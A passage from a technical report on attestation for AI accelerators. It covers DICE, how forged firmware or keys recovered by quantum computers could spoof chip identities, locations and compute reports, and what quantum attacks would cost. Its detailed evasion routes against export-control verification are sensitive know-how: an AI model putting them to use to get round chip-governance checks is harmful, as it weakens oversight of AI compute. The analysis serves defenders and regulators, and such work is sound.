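Attestation may still reveal the forgery, because it relies on hashes and on secrets that the attacker does not have. The clearest example is a chip with a Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which derives the chip's keys partly from the firmware it is about to run. Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) sets out what happens each time the chip resets:

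1. The engine starts. Only the engine can read the chip's fused secret, $u$.
2. It computes $H(F)$, the hash of the first layer of firmware, $F$.
3. It combines the two into a new secret, for example $c = \mathrm{HMAC}(u, H(F))$.
4. It blocks access to $u$ until the next reset and erases any traces from memory.
5. It starts $F$ and passes $c$ to it.

HMAC is a keyed hash, so nobody can predict $c$ without knowing $u$ or recover $u$ from $c$. The firmware then uses $c$ to generate its signing keys. In the arrangement that *The Lazarus Effect* (2020) describes, these are a device key and an "alias" key. The device key signs a certificate for the alias key, and the alias key identifies the device in attestation.

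Suppose the chip leaves the factory with approved firmware $A$. The engine computes $c_A = \mathrm{HMAC}(u, H(A))$, the firmware derives a device key from $c_A$, and the manufacturer certifies the public half. Later, the owner installs altered firmware $B$ with a forged signature. Secure boot accepts $B$, but the engine doesn't use the signature in its calculation. It hashes $B$, gets a different result and passes on $c_B = \mathrm{HMAC}(u, H(B))$.

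The forged firmware can derive a device key from $c_B$, but the manufacturer has never certified that key. $H(A)$ may well be public, but the attacker also needs $u$ to compute $c_A$, and the engine locked $u$ away before $B$ started. When a verifier asks for a report, the chip either signs it with an uncertified key or sends no valid signature. The attacker would escape detection if $B$ had the same hash as $A$, but Shor's algorithm does not help find such a file.

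A DICE-style chip can also have a permanent identity key, as the ConnectX-8 network card does. According to NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, at each boot the card creates a certificate containing the hash of its first mutable code. If that code were forged, the certificate chain would still lead back to NVIDIA, but the hash should be wrong. A verifier would detect the forgery only if it compared the hash with a reference value.

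The same method works for later layers of firmware. Google's *Open Profile for DICE* explains that each program can repeat the calculation before it starts the next one. A genuine first layer therefore gives a forged second layer the wrong secret. If the first layer is forged, its reports about later layers can't be trusted, but the engine has already hashed that first layer.

### Where DICE detection can fail

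A device key can change without tampering, because a genuine security patch to the first layer also changes $H(F)$, and with it the derived secret and the device key. The Trusted Computing Group leaves manufacturers to handle these changes and notes that they may have to certify the new identity. A manufacturer that certified any new key from a known chip, without checking the firmware that produced it, could certify a key derived from forged firmware.

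Some chips also let the manufacturer update the engine. The specification permits this but does not require the engine to measure its own updates, so an update may leave the derived secret unchanged. If the updates rely on an RSA or elliptic-curve signature, an attacker who can forge that signature could install an altered engine with access to $u$. That engine could compute $c_A$ while running $B$, and the chip would then use a certified key to sign a report that lists approved firmware. A DICE chip can therefore reliably expose forged firmware only if its engine cannot be updated or if quantum-resistant signatures protect the updates.

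Approved firmware can also leak the derived secret through a bug, and the Trusted Computing Group warns that a leak could let someone impersonate the device. The manufacturer can fix the bug with an update, which replaces the leaked secret with a new one. Verifiers must then stop accepting the old identity.

Even a perfect DICE chip can report only on the firmware it has started since its last reset. An owner could run forged firmware for most of the day, restart with the genuine version and pass attestation. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence checks GPUs daily or on demand, so an owner who could predict the checks might avoid detection. Frequent checks at unpredictable times would make this harder, especially during a training run on thousands of GPUs, because restarting them all would take time and interrupt the work.

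Attestation also leaves enforcement to someone else. If a company has declared its chips to a regulator, a failed or missing report gives the regulator a reason to investigate. A smuggler has never declared the chips, so he doesn't need to send reports, and the chips will keep working once the licence check is removed.

### When forged code can use the identity key

On a simpler chip, with an identity key in its fuses and no DICE engine, any firmware that secure boot accepts can use the key. Forged firmware could then write a report containing the approved measurements, add the verifier's random number and have the chip sign it. The verifier would accept this false report because it comes from a real chip with a genuine certificate chain and contains the right hashes.

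The forged code can do this without reading the private key. Some chips let firmware request signatures without revealing the key, and the attacker can exploit that for as long as the chip is running. Code that can read the key is more dangerous, because the attacker could copy the key and answer verifiers from another machine. An attacker who broke only the firmware-signing key could run forged firmware on 10,000 chips and collect 10,000 identity keys. This would work only on chips the attacker could reach, and it would not create the certificates needed for phantom chips.

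The H100 has features of both designs. Its attestation key depends partly on firmware measurements, so forged firmware should lead to a different key. But the permanent identity key certifies each new attestation key, and genuine updates also produce new keys, so the change would not look suspicious. To detect the forgery, a verifier would need a correct measurement, in either the report or the certificate, that the forged code could not change.

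Gu and colleagues say that the H100's attestation certificate contains the public attestation key, but they do not mention a firmware hash like the one in the ConnectX-8's certificates. If the H100's certificate has none, the 64 measurement records in the attestation report are the only evidence of which firmware is running. Code that could fill in those records and use the attestation key could list the approved values.

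Forged first mutable code might not have that much access, because it runs on the GSP, while SEC2 reportedly has sole access to the permanent identity key. Gu and colleagues could not establish how the two processors work together, so it is unclear whether forged GSP code could take control of SEC2. A verifier should therefore not assume that an H100 report would expose forged firmware.

For Caliptra's most valuable secrets, the CHIPS Alliance threat model assumes that the attacker controls all changeable code on the chip, including Caliptra's own privileged firmware. A forged firmware signature would give an attacker no more control than that. If the hardware protects these secrets as intended, forged firmware should be unable to read the fused seed from which Caliptra derives its identity keys.

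Caliptra could sign a false report even if the seed stays secret. It can sign reports on behalf of other processors, and in some configurations the rest of the chip has to measure the code it starts and send Caliptra the results. If forged code sent the first of those measurements, the report that Caliptra signs could be false. The chip maker can prevent this by having read-only code take the first measurement before any forged code can run.

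### Version fuses, key revocation and encryption

Many chips have fuses that record the oldest firmware version the chip may run, and the manufacturer or owner can raise this minimum but never lower it. Petrie relies on this protection to stop owners from going back to genuine firmware that lacks the licence check. It does not stop an attacker with the firmware-signing key, because the chip checks only that the version number is high enough, and the attacker can write any number into the forged image before signing it.

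The same fuses could help a saboteur. Caliptra, from CHIPS Alliance, has a 128-bit fuse field for the firmware version. If forged firmware could set the minimum accepted version on such a chip to the highest possible value, the chip might reject all the manufacturer's later updates.

Revoking the compromised key and switching to a spare would stop someone who had merely stolen the key, but it would only delay an attacker who can break the spare too. Caliptra's fuse list has room to revoke four elliptic-curve keys, so an attacker might need to repeat the calculation up to four times. Revocation would stop the attack only if the chip then required a quantum-resistant signature. Some first-generation Caliptra chips may already require one, if their makers turned on the LMS check that CHIPS Alliance made optional.

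The chip also has to receive the revocation. According to an NVIDIA product brief quoted by Petrie, the external security controller on one H100 model supports both rollback protection and key revocation. An owner who wants to use forged firmware has no reason to install an update that revokes the old key, and a smuggler can keep the server offline. Revoking the only key that a chip trusts might also make the chip reject its genuine firmware.

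On boards with the external controller, forged firmware might have to pass a second check. If the controller uses a separate key, the attacker would have to break that key too. But an owner may be able to bypass the controller. CHIPS Alliance warns that a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate security chip, for example by placing a device on the connection to the memory that stores the firmware. The owner would have to do this on every board, which would remove one of the main advantages of a forged signature.

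Encryption could be a stronger defence. NVIDIA says it introduced encrypted firmware with its Turing and Ampere generations. If a chip runs only firmware encrypted and authenticated with a secret symmetric key, an attacker who recovers only the RSA key cannot make an image the chip will accept. But every chip that loads the same encrypted file must be able to decrypt it, so a physical attack that extracted the key from one chip could defeat the protection on all of them.

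Encryption that only hides the code would give weaker protection. If the chip also accepts unencrypted images, an attacker can leave the forged one unencrypted. Hiding the code would still make the attack harder, because someone who wants to remove a licence check must first find it in firmware for poorly documented hardware. NVIDIA's announcement does not say whether Hopper GPUs require encryption for the first mutable code. The Linux kernel documentation lists no decryption key in the start-up message, but the key could be inside the chip, so encryption might still stop an attacker who had recovered the RSA key.

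## What an attacker can do with a forged chip identity

An attacker who recovered chips' identity keys could mislead the verifiers who rely on attestation to learn where chips are, what they are running and how many exist. Secure boot does not use identity keys, so even an attacker who had every identity key in a data centre could not make a chip run altered firmware without the firmware-signing key.

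An attacker who has a chip's device identity key can impersonate only that chip, but one who has a manufacturer certificate key can certify any number of chips that don't exist.

### Impersonating a real chip

An attacker who computes an H100's private identity key from the public key in its certificate can make an ordinary computer impersonate that GPU. When a verifier sends a random number, the computer can answer with a signed report that lists approved measurements and has a certificate chain ending at NVIDIA's genuine root. The report will pass every check. The real GPU keeps working with its own copy of the key and contains no trace of the attack.

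Impersonating 1,000 chips takes 1,000 quantum calculations, one for each key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a location check fails if an owner can read a chip's private key and load it onto another device. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure in which an attempt to extract the key could make the chip destroy itself, but a quantum attacker could calculate the key without opening the enclosure.

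Impersonation also threatens people who rent computing. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) explains that someone who extracts attestation keys through physical access can make an unprotected machine look like one that hides its data from the operator. A key recovered with a quantum computer would have the same effect. A customer who trusted the false attestation might send a valuable AI model to a machine whose operator can copy it.

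### Creating phantom chips

An attacker who has a manufacturer's certificate key can generate new device keys on a laptop and sign a certificate for each one. The one quantum calculation that recovers the manufacturer's key is therefore enough to create thousands of phantom chips, each with its own identity and a valid certificate chain.

An attacker with a root key has the most freedom, because they can certify false intermediate keys for any product. With a factory-level key, they can certify any number of devices, but only ones that could plausibly have come from that factory. The manufacturer can also respond more easily to a broken factory-level key. NVIDIA has several such keys at each factory for the TPMs in its switch trays, so it could revoke one and issue new certificates to the genuine devices that depended on it. If the root key were broken, every verifier would have to replace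 its trusted copy of that key.

The attacker can also issue a false certificate for a real chip, combining that chip's serial number with a public key the attacker chose. A verifier that recognises chips by serial number would accept it. By breaking one manufacturer key, the attacker could then impersonate an entire fleet without attacking the individual device keys. A verifier that had recorded each chip's public key would detect that the key in the certificate did not match.

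### Effects on export controls and agreements

*5G CATS* (2026) notes in its comparison of ways to track chips that NVIDIA's attestation service does not show where a GPU is. A location check therefore also times the signed reply. Normally, a stand-in device left in the data centre would have to forward each request to the real chip, and the delay would reveal the distance. With the chip's recovered key, the stand-in can sign the reply itself and send it immediately. The real chip could then be in another country while the regulator's records still place it in its registered building.

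A chip's owner can also use a recovered key to make a modified chip appear compliant. Without the firmware-signing key, the owner cannot write new firmware, but might run an old, genuinely signed version with a known flaw, turn off a required setting or tamper with the circuits. The forged report would list the current firmware and the required settings. O'Gara and colleagues also discuss chips that sign measurements of how much computing they have done, so that regulators can identify large training runs. The owner of a busy chip could use its recovered key to sign a lower figure.

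Licences that name a single device are harder to misuse, because a licence issued to a phantom chip would not unlock a real chip. But a regulator might renew licences only for chips that pass a location check. If a stand-in passed the check for a smuggled chip, the regulator would issue a genuine licence, and the owner could send it to the chip abroad. Even an off-switch circuit whose licence key had not been broken would accept it.

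O'Gara and colleagues also consider accelerators that authenticate one another before exchanging data, with a cap on how many can connect. They worry that a few compromised devices could bridge supposedly separate clusters. A device with a forged certificate might do the same without anyone tampering with an accelerator.

Phantom chips matter most when a regulator or treaty partner counts chips. A state might want to exaggerate its stock before an agreement to reduce it. Suppose it has 1,000 accelerators, declares 1,500 and promises to retire half. It could retire the 500 phantoms and 250 real chips, leaving 750 in service instead of the 500 that an honest declaration would have left. An operator could also sell chips secretly and use phantoms to keep its total unchanged, if the verifier checked only the number of valid identities.

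### Backdated reports

A regulator might keep attestation reports for years in case of a prosecution or a treaty dispute. Their value as evidence depends on only the chip having been able to sign them. Once a chip's key can be recovered, anyone who has it can sign a report with any past date. The chip's owner could forge a clean record for months when the chip was abroad, or a rival could forge evidence of a violation. The owner could also claim that a genuine, damaging report was forged.

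*Towards Quantum-Resistant Trusted Computing* (2026) describes the verifier's random number as a guard against replayed reports, but the number protects only a verifier who has just chosen it. A court that sees the report ten years later has to trust the verifier's records of whether and when it sent the number.

Replacing the signature with a code based on a shared secret would resist Shor's algorithm, but a verifier that holds the same secret could have written the report itself. *AMORT-V1* (2026), a design for industrial controllers, addresses this problem by combining prior commitments with a chain of values that only the device can compute. A third party can later use the chain to verify which device produced a report. The designers tested it on seven Raspberry Pi computers. AI accelerators would need new firmware to do anything similar.

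For chips already in service, a regulator can protect old reports with hashes. If 1,000 chips each send a report every day, the regulator can put the day's reports in one file and give the file's 32-byte hash to several independent organisations. Years later, anyone could confirm that the file existed on that date and had not changed since. The regulator must do this before an attacker can forge the signatures, and outsiders may not know when that becomes possible, since a government could keep its quantum computer secret. The hash also establishes only a report's age, so the report may have been false from the start if the chip was already running compromised firmware.

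### Keys for reference values, revocation and results

Attestation also depends on signatures that the chip does not make. An attacker who forges these might deceive a verifier without forging a chip identity.

An attacker could target the reference values, the list of approved firmware against which a verifier checks a device's report. According to NVIDIA's *COSE Validation*, the company signs these values for its networking devices under a separate chain of root, intermediate and product keys. The certificates are on public web pages, so anyone can obtain the public keys. If these are RSA or elliptic-curve keys, an attacker could recover a private key and add altered firmware to the list. If a device with a permanent identity key ran that firmware, its accurate report would then pass. The attacker would still need the firmware-signing key to make the device run the code, and would have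 to get the false list to the verifier. Without the firmware-signing key, the attacker could still approve an old, flawed version or make genuine firmware fail the comparison.

Revocation checks also depend on signatures. When a verifier asks whether a certificate is still valid, it checks the signature on the response and confirms that the response includes the random number it sent with the request, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*. An attacker who can forge the signature can include the right number, and could make a revoked certificate seem valid or a genuine chip seem revoked. A manufacturer that revoked certificates in response to a quantum attack would therefore also have to protect the revocation responses from forgery.

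A verifier's results may be an even easier target. NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service issues its results as signed tokens and publishes the public key for checking them. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* also describes a verifier that returns a signed result. An attacker who recovered such a verifier's private signing key could issue a passing result for any chip, real or phantom, to anyone who relied on the verifier. This key should also be the easiest to replace, because it is on the verifier's servers and replacing it would not affect the chips.

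Organisations that check reports themselves still depend partly on the vendor. Intel says its Trust Authority can use a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, which still gets its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. A forged reference file or revocation response could therefore still fool this verifier, although a forged token would not.

### Enrolment lists

An enrolment list is a verifier's own record of the public keys of real chips, made before anyone could forge a chip identity. A phantom chip has a valid certificate, but its key is not on the list, so the verifier rejects it. The list does not stop impersonation, because the attacker uses a real chip's key, which is on the list.

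The list could store a 32-byte hash of each chip's public key, which would take only 32 megabytes for a million chips and would not reveal the public keys that a quantum attacker needs. But the list's integrity cannot depend on an RSA or elliptic-curve signature, because an attacker could forge one on a new version that includes phantoms. Several organisations could keep separate copies of the list and compare hashes of those copies.

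A central register of AI chips could provide the basis. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining a register with timing checks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, keep a register of serial numbers and owners. To stop phantoms reliably, the register would also need the chips' public keys. Otherwise, an attacker could put a real serial number in a forged certificate.

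Google already runs a register of roughly this kind for servers with Intel processors. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* explains how customers can look up the hardware behind a rented machine. According to Flashbots, a blockchain research organisation, the processor's certificate contains a unique identifier, and a single request to Google's public registry shows whether the processor belongs to Google. This check exposes an ordinary machine in someone's basement. But as Flashbots describes it, the check covers only the identifier, not the public key, so an attacker who had broken Intel's certificate key might pass it by copying an identifier from a real Google server.

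Intel's proposed alternative, Platform Ownership Endorsement, lets any data-centre operator sign a statement that a particular machine is in its inventory. This would stop phantoms only while nobody could forge the operator's signature. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that a dishonest operator could also defeat it without a quantum computer, by removing a machine from the building. The machine would keep passing the check until the endorsement expired or the operator updated the inventory.

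*Proof of Cloud* (2025) links the processor's report to a second report from a TPM that the data centre vouches for. An attacker would have to forge both, but TPMs now in service generally use RSA or elliptic-curve keys too, so the second report mainly increases the number of quantum calculations the attacker must run.

Keeping a list current is difficult once forgery is possible. A factory reset gives an Intel platform a new identity and invalidates its old endorsements, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. This is useful after a theft, but the new identity then has to be enrolled, and someone could enrol a phantom instead unless an inspector saw the machine. On chips whose identity keys depend on their firmware, some genuine updates would also require new entries. The H100 avoids this because its identity key is permanent.

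### Duplicates, timing and fingerprints

A verifier could check whether the same chip identity is being used in two places. This would reveal an outsider impersonating a chip that its honest owner is still using, but both replies would carry valid signatures, so the verifier could not tell from them which was genuine. An attacker might create a clone to cast suspicion on the owner. A smuggler can avoid detection by keeping the real chip offline while the clone replies. The check would also miss phantom chips, since each has a different key and so creates no duplicate.

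Response timing does not depend on signatures, but it only helps locate the responder, which could be a stand-in using a recovered key instead of the real chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) calculates the greatest possible distance to the responder as $r = \tfrac{1}{2}\rho\kappa c$, where $\rho$ is the round-trip time, $c$ is the speed of light and $\kappa$, about two-thirds, allows for the slower speed in optical fibre. A reply in 0.79 milliseconds puts the responder within 79 kilometres. Alpay and Alpay combined measurements from 168 points on the internet to place a rented B200 GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre. A slow reply reveals much less, because the operator can add delay.

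Physical differences between chips might provide an identity with no key to break. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, designed their method to defend against physical key extraction, but it would also resist Shor's algorithm. Their program makes parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and manufacturing variations affect the order in which they finish. The manufacturer would record results before selling the chip, and a verifier would later ask for the same test.

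Tee and Happel tested 24 H200 GPUs, using two seeds (starting values) and ten runs for each. Matching one new run against the stored results identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better of two runs raised this to 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%. They say the method still needs tests on more chips, at different temperatures and after transport. They also have to show that nobody can simulate a chip fast enough to fake its answer.

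The time each test takes creates two further difficulties. One run lasts about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal in optical fibre to travel 2,900 kilometres and back. The verifier also needs a new seed for every check, or the owner could replay an old answer. Recording enough seeds for five years of daily checks would take nearly 12 hours per chip, with the eight stored runs per seed that Tee and Happel used. Chips already sold would also have to be recorded, while their identity keys could still establish which chip was which.

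Alpay and Alpay fingerprint GPUs by measuring how long different parts of the chip take to reach memory. The pattern barely changed during six hours at full load. Their classifier perfectly separated two Blackwell GPUs of different models, which does not show that the method can distinguish two chips of the same model. Because the pattern stays the same from one check to the next, Tee and Happel's objection to fixed fingerprints seems to apply. An owner could record the pattern and send the recording from somewhere else.

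### Inspecting the hardware

Avellar and Grunewald rate three ways of locating chips as highly effective: on-site inspections, random return requests and timing checks. Timing checks depend most directly on the chips' identity keys. Inspections and return requests can work without the keys, but they take more labour and need the owner's cooperation.

Smugglers can also deceive on-site inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly conspired to smuggle AI chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme involved non-working replica servers with copied labels and serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and then running attestation on a powered-on chip. With an identity forged by a quantum attack, a replica with a small computer inside could pass that second check. Inspectors could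 disconnect the machine from the network and give it a demanding calculation, which the small computer could not finish in time.

In a random return, the regulator picks serial numbers and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from abroad. Data centres already replace faulty GPUs, about 0.45% of them a year in a study of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite. Staff would still need training to recognise replicas and swapped labels, and a government that had smuggled the chips itself might refuse the request.

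### Four outcomes for 1,000 chips

Suppose a regulator has registered 1,000 accelerators in one data centre. Genuine firmware caps how much computing each chip can do, and every chip must send a daily report that passes a location check. The owner secretly moves 100 of the chips abroad and wants to remove the cap from all 1,000. Suppose also that altered firmware changes a chip's identity key, so a chip running it cannot sign an acceptable report on its own.

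The table shows the result if the owner uses every broken key as fully as possible. If the regulator has an enrolment list, it checks the chips' public keys; otherwise it recognises chips by the serial numbers in their certificates.

| Keys broken | Computing cap | Daily reports | Quantum calculations without an enrolment list | Quantum calculations with an enrolment list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Applies to all 1,000 | 900 pass; 100 are missing or late | 0 | 0 |
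| Firmware only | Removed from all 1,000 | 900 fail; 100 are missing or late | 1 | 1 |
| Identity only | Applies to all 1,000 | 1,000 pass | 1 | 100 |
| Both | Removed from all 1,000 | 1,000 pass | 2 | 1,001 |

If neither key is broken, the regulator learns within a day that 100 chips have stopped reporting properly. The chips still work abroad, but only up to the cap.

With the firmware-signing key, the owner can remove the cap on every chip but cannot hide the change. A more careful owner would alter only the 100 chips abroad and leave genuine firmware on the other 900, whose reports would still pass. If the chips were simpler and let forged firmware copy their identity keys, the owner could collect all 1,000 keys and hide everything after a single quantum calculation.

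An owner who can forge only chip identities can use stand-ins to answer for the 100 missing chips. The regulator then sees a complete fleet, but the missing chips, which are abroad, are still subject to the cap. If there is no enrolment list, the owner needs only the manufacturer's certificate key, and could also use it to add 200 phantom chips, raising the apparent total to 1,200. An enrolment list would exclude the phantom chips and force the owner to break the device key of each missing chip.

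An owner who can forge both firmware signatures and chip identities can remove every cap and still submit 1,000 acceptable reports. The list of device keys makes the largest difference in this case. Without the list, the owner breaks the firmware-signing key and the manufacturer certificate key, then certifies the new identities that the altered firmware produces. If the list exists, the owner must break the firmware-signing key and all 1,000 listed device keys.

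A request to return 20 randomly chosen chips would have about an 88% chance of including at least one of the 100 abroad. The request might reveal nothing about the altered firmware on the other 900, but the building's electricity use could show that those chips had run longer than the cap allowed.

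## How much quantum computing each key would take to break

In the example of 1,000 chips, the owner had to run anywhere from one to 1,001 quantum calculations. Whether 1,001 is a serious obstacle depends on how long each calculation takes and how large a quantum computer it needs. Nobody has built a machine that could do even one, so researchers estimate the time and size from designs on paper. Most of these estimates are for RSA-2048 or 256-bit elliptic curves. The documented keys on AI chips are longer, so the estimates have to be scaled up for them.

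### How researchers estimate the cost of an attack

Researchers first write the algorithm as a circuit, a fixed sequence of operations on logical qubits. They then count the most logical qubits the circuit uses at once and the number of Toffoli gates it performs. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and quantum arithmetic uses it much as ordinary arithmetic uses AND. Error-corrected machines can do many other operations with little overhead, but each Toffoli gate uses up specially prepared "magic states", so the number of Toffoli gates largely determines the running time.

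The next step is to convert the number of logical qubits into a number of physical qubits, the devices on the quantum chip. Researchers commonly assume that one in 1,000 physical operations fails, but an attack may need billions of gates without a serious error. Error correction closes this gap by spreading each logical qubit over many physical ones and constantly checking them for errors. Making magic states and moving data require additional physical qubits.

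Running time depends on the hardware's speed. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, the paper with Google's estimate for a 256-bit curve, assume that the control electronics need 10 microseconds to read a measurement and choose the next operation. They add 50% for overhead. A circuit with 70 million Toffoli gates, performed one after another, then takes

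$$7\times10^{7}\times 10\ \mu\text{s}\times 1.5 = 1{,}050\ \text{s},$$

or about 18 minutes.

That calculation is for superconducting qubits, which can complete a round of error correction in about a microsecond. Basic operations on trapped ions and neutral atoms are 100 to 1,000 times slower, and making up some of the difference would take a great many extra qubits. To run the 70 million gates in nine minutes, a machine must produce half a million magic states per second. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a superconducting machine could produce them with 25,000 physical qubits, while a machine with 100-microsecond rounds would need 2.5 million.

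An estimate of this kind doesn't show that anyone will be able to build the machine, because engineers may not be able to keep error rates as low across half a million qubits as they have on a hundred. It also isn't a lower limit, because a better algorithm can reduce the computing required without any change in hardware. The published figures also leave out the unspecified discoveries by AI companies that the US National Security Agency cited in December 2026 (The Korea Times, *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum*, 2026).

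### Estimates for RSA-2048

In 2019, the leading estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits running for eight hours. Craig Gidney of Google reduced the estimate to under a million qubits in May 2025. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) gives his figures as 1,399 logical qubits, 897,864 physical qubits (about 640 per logical qubit) and less than a week.

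Gidney saved qubits by splitting up the arithmetic. His circuit works with remainders modulo about 21,000 small primes, one prime at a time, so it never has to store a full 2,048-bit intermediate result. This takes more gates, about 6.5 billion in total. One run lasts about 12 hours, according to *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (2026), and the attack needs about nine runs, or between four and five days.

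Two papers from November 2026 reduced the number of gates the circuit needs. In *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, Sharma and Lau (2026) noticed that the circuit looks up a table entry for each prime using the same address, so one lookup can serve several primes. Their best version needs 2.55 billion Toffoli gates and 1,806 logical qubits. In *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis via LLM-Driven Verifiable Quantum*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to search for a better design and let up to 24 primes share a lookup. Their design needs 978 million Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits.

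These are logical counts, and the time saved on a real machine may be smaller. Sharma and Lau found that wide shared lookups speed up the attack on some hardware but slow it down on a compact neutral-atom machine. Their count for Gidney's original circuit was also 36 logical qubits higher than his because his formula leaves out some temporary qubits, so small differences between papers mean little.

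### Estimates for a 256-bit curve

In March 2026, Google published its estimate for breaking secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin uses. One circuit needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and another needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. Either would run on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the first in about 23 minutes and the second in about 18. Gidney's circuit for RSA-2048 needs a similar number of logical qubits but about 70 to 90 times as many Toffoli gates.

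Google kept the circuits secret so that nobody could copy them, and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check a claim without seeing the evidence behind it. The proof shows that Google has a circuit of the stated size that correctly added points on the curve for 9,000 random inputs. Adding points takes more computation than any other part of the attack, so this is good evidence for the logical counts. The proof does not cover the hardware assumptions.

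Other researchers have since confirmed that such circuits are possible. Żarski and colleagues report that in June 2026 an independent team openly published a design that needs similar resources. By late July, entrants in a public competition had produced a point-addition circuit whose score, the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates, was less than half that of the reference design. Some resources are counted differently for the two designs, so the real improvement may be slightly smaller.

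### Smaller machines with less proven hardware

Several groups have proposed attacks with tens of thousands of physical qubits. These attacks rely on hardware or error-correction codes that use fewer physical qubits per logical qubit, but engineers have less experience with such hardware and codes than with Google's approach.

Live Trading News' *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (2026) reports IonQ's 8 September estimate for trapped ions, which is for the same curve that Google studied. It also covers a post by the company Iceberg Quantum, which gave figures for RSA-2048 without publishing a paper, and a preprint on neutral atoms by Madelyn Cain and co-authors. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* gives the neutral-atom figure for RSA-2048. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, most of whom work at the French company Alice & Bob, studied both kinds of key on "cat qubits"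 in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026). Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed to suppress one of the two main types of error.

| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, May 2025 | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Cain and co-authors, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | A few days |
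| Cain and co-authors, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 26,000 | About seven months |
| IonQ, September 2026 | 256-bit curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Iceberg Quantum, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 72,000 | 3.7 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | About 1 hour |

The cat-qubit figures, which look like the best in the table, depend on a qubit that goes about 100 years without flipping between 0 and 1. The longest peer-reviewed time for a qubit that researchers could also control is 22 seconds, according to Live Trading News, and Alice & Bob has reported a preliminary 44 minutes for a single qubit. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking RSA-2048 would take 45,000 cat qubits if each went only about an hour without flipping.

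The designs for trapped ions and neutral atoms have slow operations. This matters little to an attacker who needs only one firmware-signing key or manufacturer certificate key, which may stay in use for years, but it would greatly hinder one who needs thousands of keys.

### The machines now running

Today's machines are far smaller. Quantinuum's Helios has 98 qubits and IBM's Nighthawk r2 has 120. *Quantum Horizon* (Gershteyn and Alber, 2026) lists some larger but less capable devices, up to an array of 1,180 neutral atoms from Atom Computing. It puts the most logical qubits demonstrated by June 2026 at 96. Even IonQ's design needs about 16 times as many physical qubits as the Atom Computing array has.

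Error rates are an even bigger obstacle. Live Trading News reports about 7 errors per 100,000 two-qubit logical operations on Helios. At that rate, a circuit with 70 million gates would have nearly 5,000 errors. The same article gives Helios a score of 1,504 on a benchmark that combines a machine's size with how long it can compute reliably, and puts the score needed to factor RSA-2048 at about 250 million. *Brace for impact* (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, 2025) noted that no group had yet run the whole elliptic-curve attack on even a small curve of the usual type.

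Companies plan to close the gap quickly. IonQ's roadmap lists 10,000 physical qubits for 2027, about half the number its own attack design requires, and IBM and Quantinuum both plan error-corrected machines for 2029. Independent forecasts vary widely. Dallaire-Demers and colleagues expect a 256-bit curve to be broken between 2027 and 2033 if hardware meets their assumptions. Gershteyn and Alber combined a hardware model with expert surveys and estimated about a one-in-six chance by 2035 and 60% by 2050. Their 2035 estimate ranges from 8% to 24% depending on how much weight they give the surveys.

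The Global Risk Institute asked 26 experts when a quantum computer might be able to break RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Their answers averaged a 28% to 49% chance of this happening within ten years. An attacker who wants one firmware-signing key could wait weeks or months, so a machine too slow to meet the survey's 24-hour limit could still be dangerous.

### P-384 and RSA-3072

The documented firmware-signing key on Hopper and Blackwell GPUs is RSA-3072, and the H100's identity key uses a 384-bit curve. Both are 1.5 times as long as the keys in most published estimates.

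For elliptic curves, Babbush and colleagues at Google say their method needs about $4.5n$ logical qubits for an $n$-bit curve, or about 1,730 for the 384-bit curve P-384. Scaling their two circuits in proportion to curve size gives 1,800 and 2,175. The number of gates grows faster. *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder* (Gu, Ye and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind the H100 study) estimates 1.33 billion Toffoli gates for P-256 and 4.20 billion for P-384, a ratio of 3.16. Its circuits are much less efficient than Google's, but the ratio is close to the $1.5^3 \approx 3.4$ expected from cubic growth. Multiplying Google's gate counts by 3.2 to 3.4 gives between 220 and 305 million gates, which would take roughly 55 to 76 minutes.

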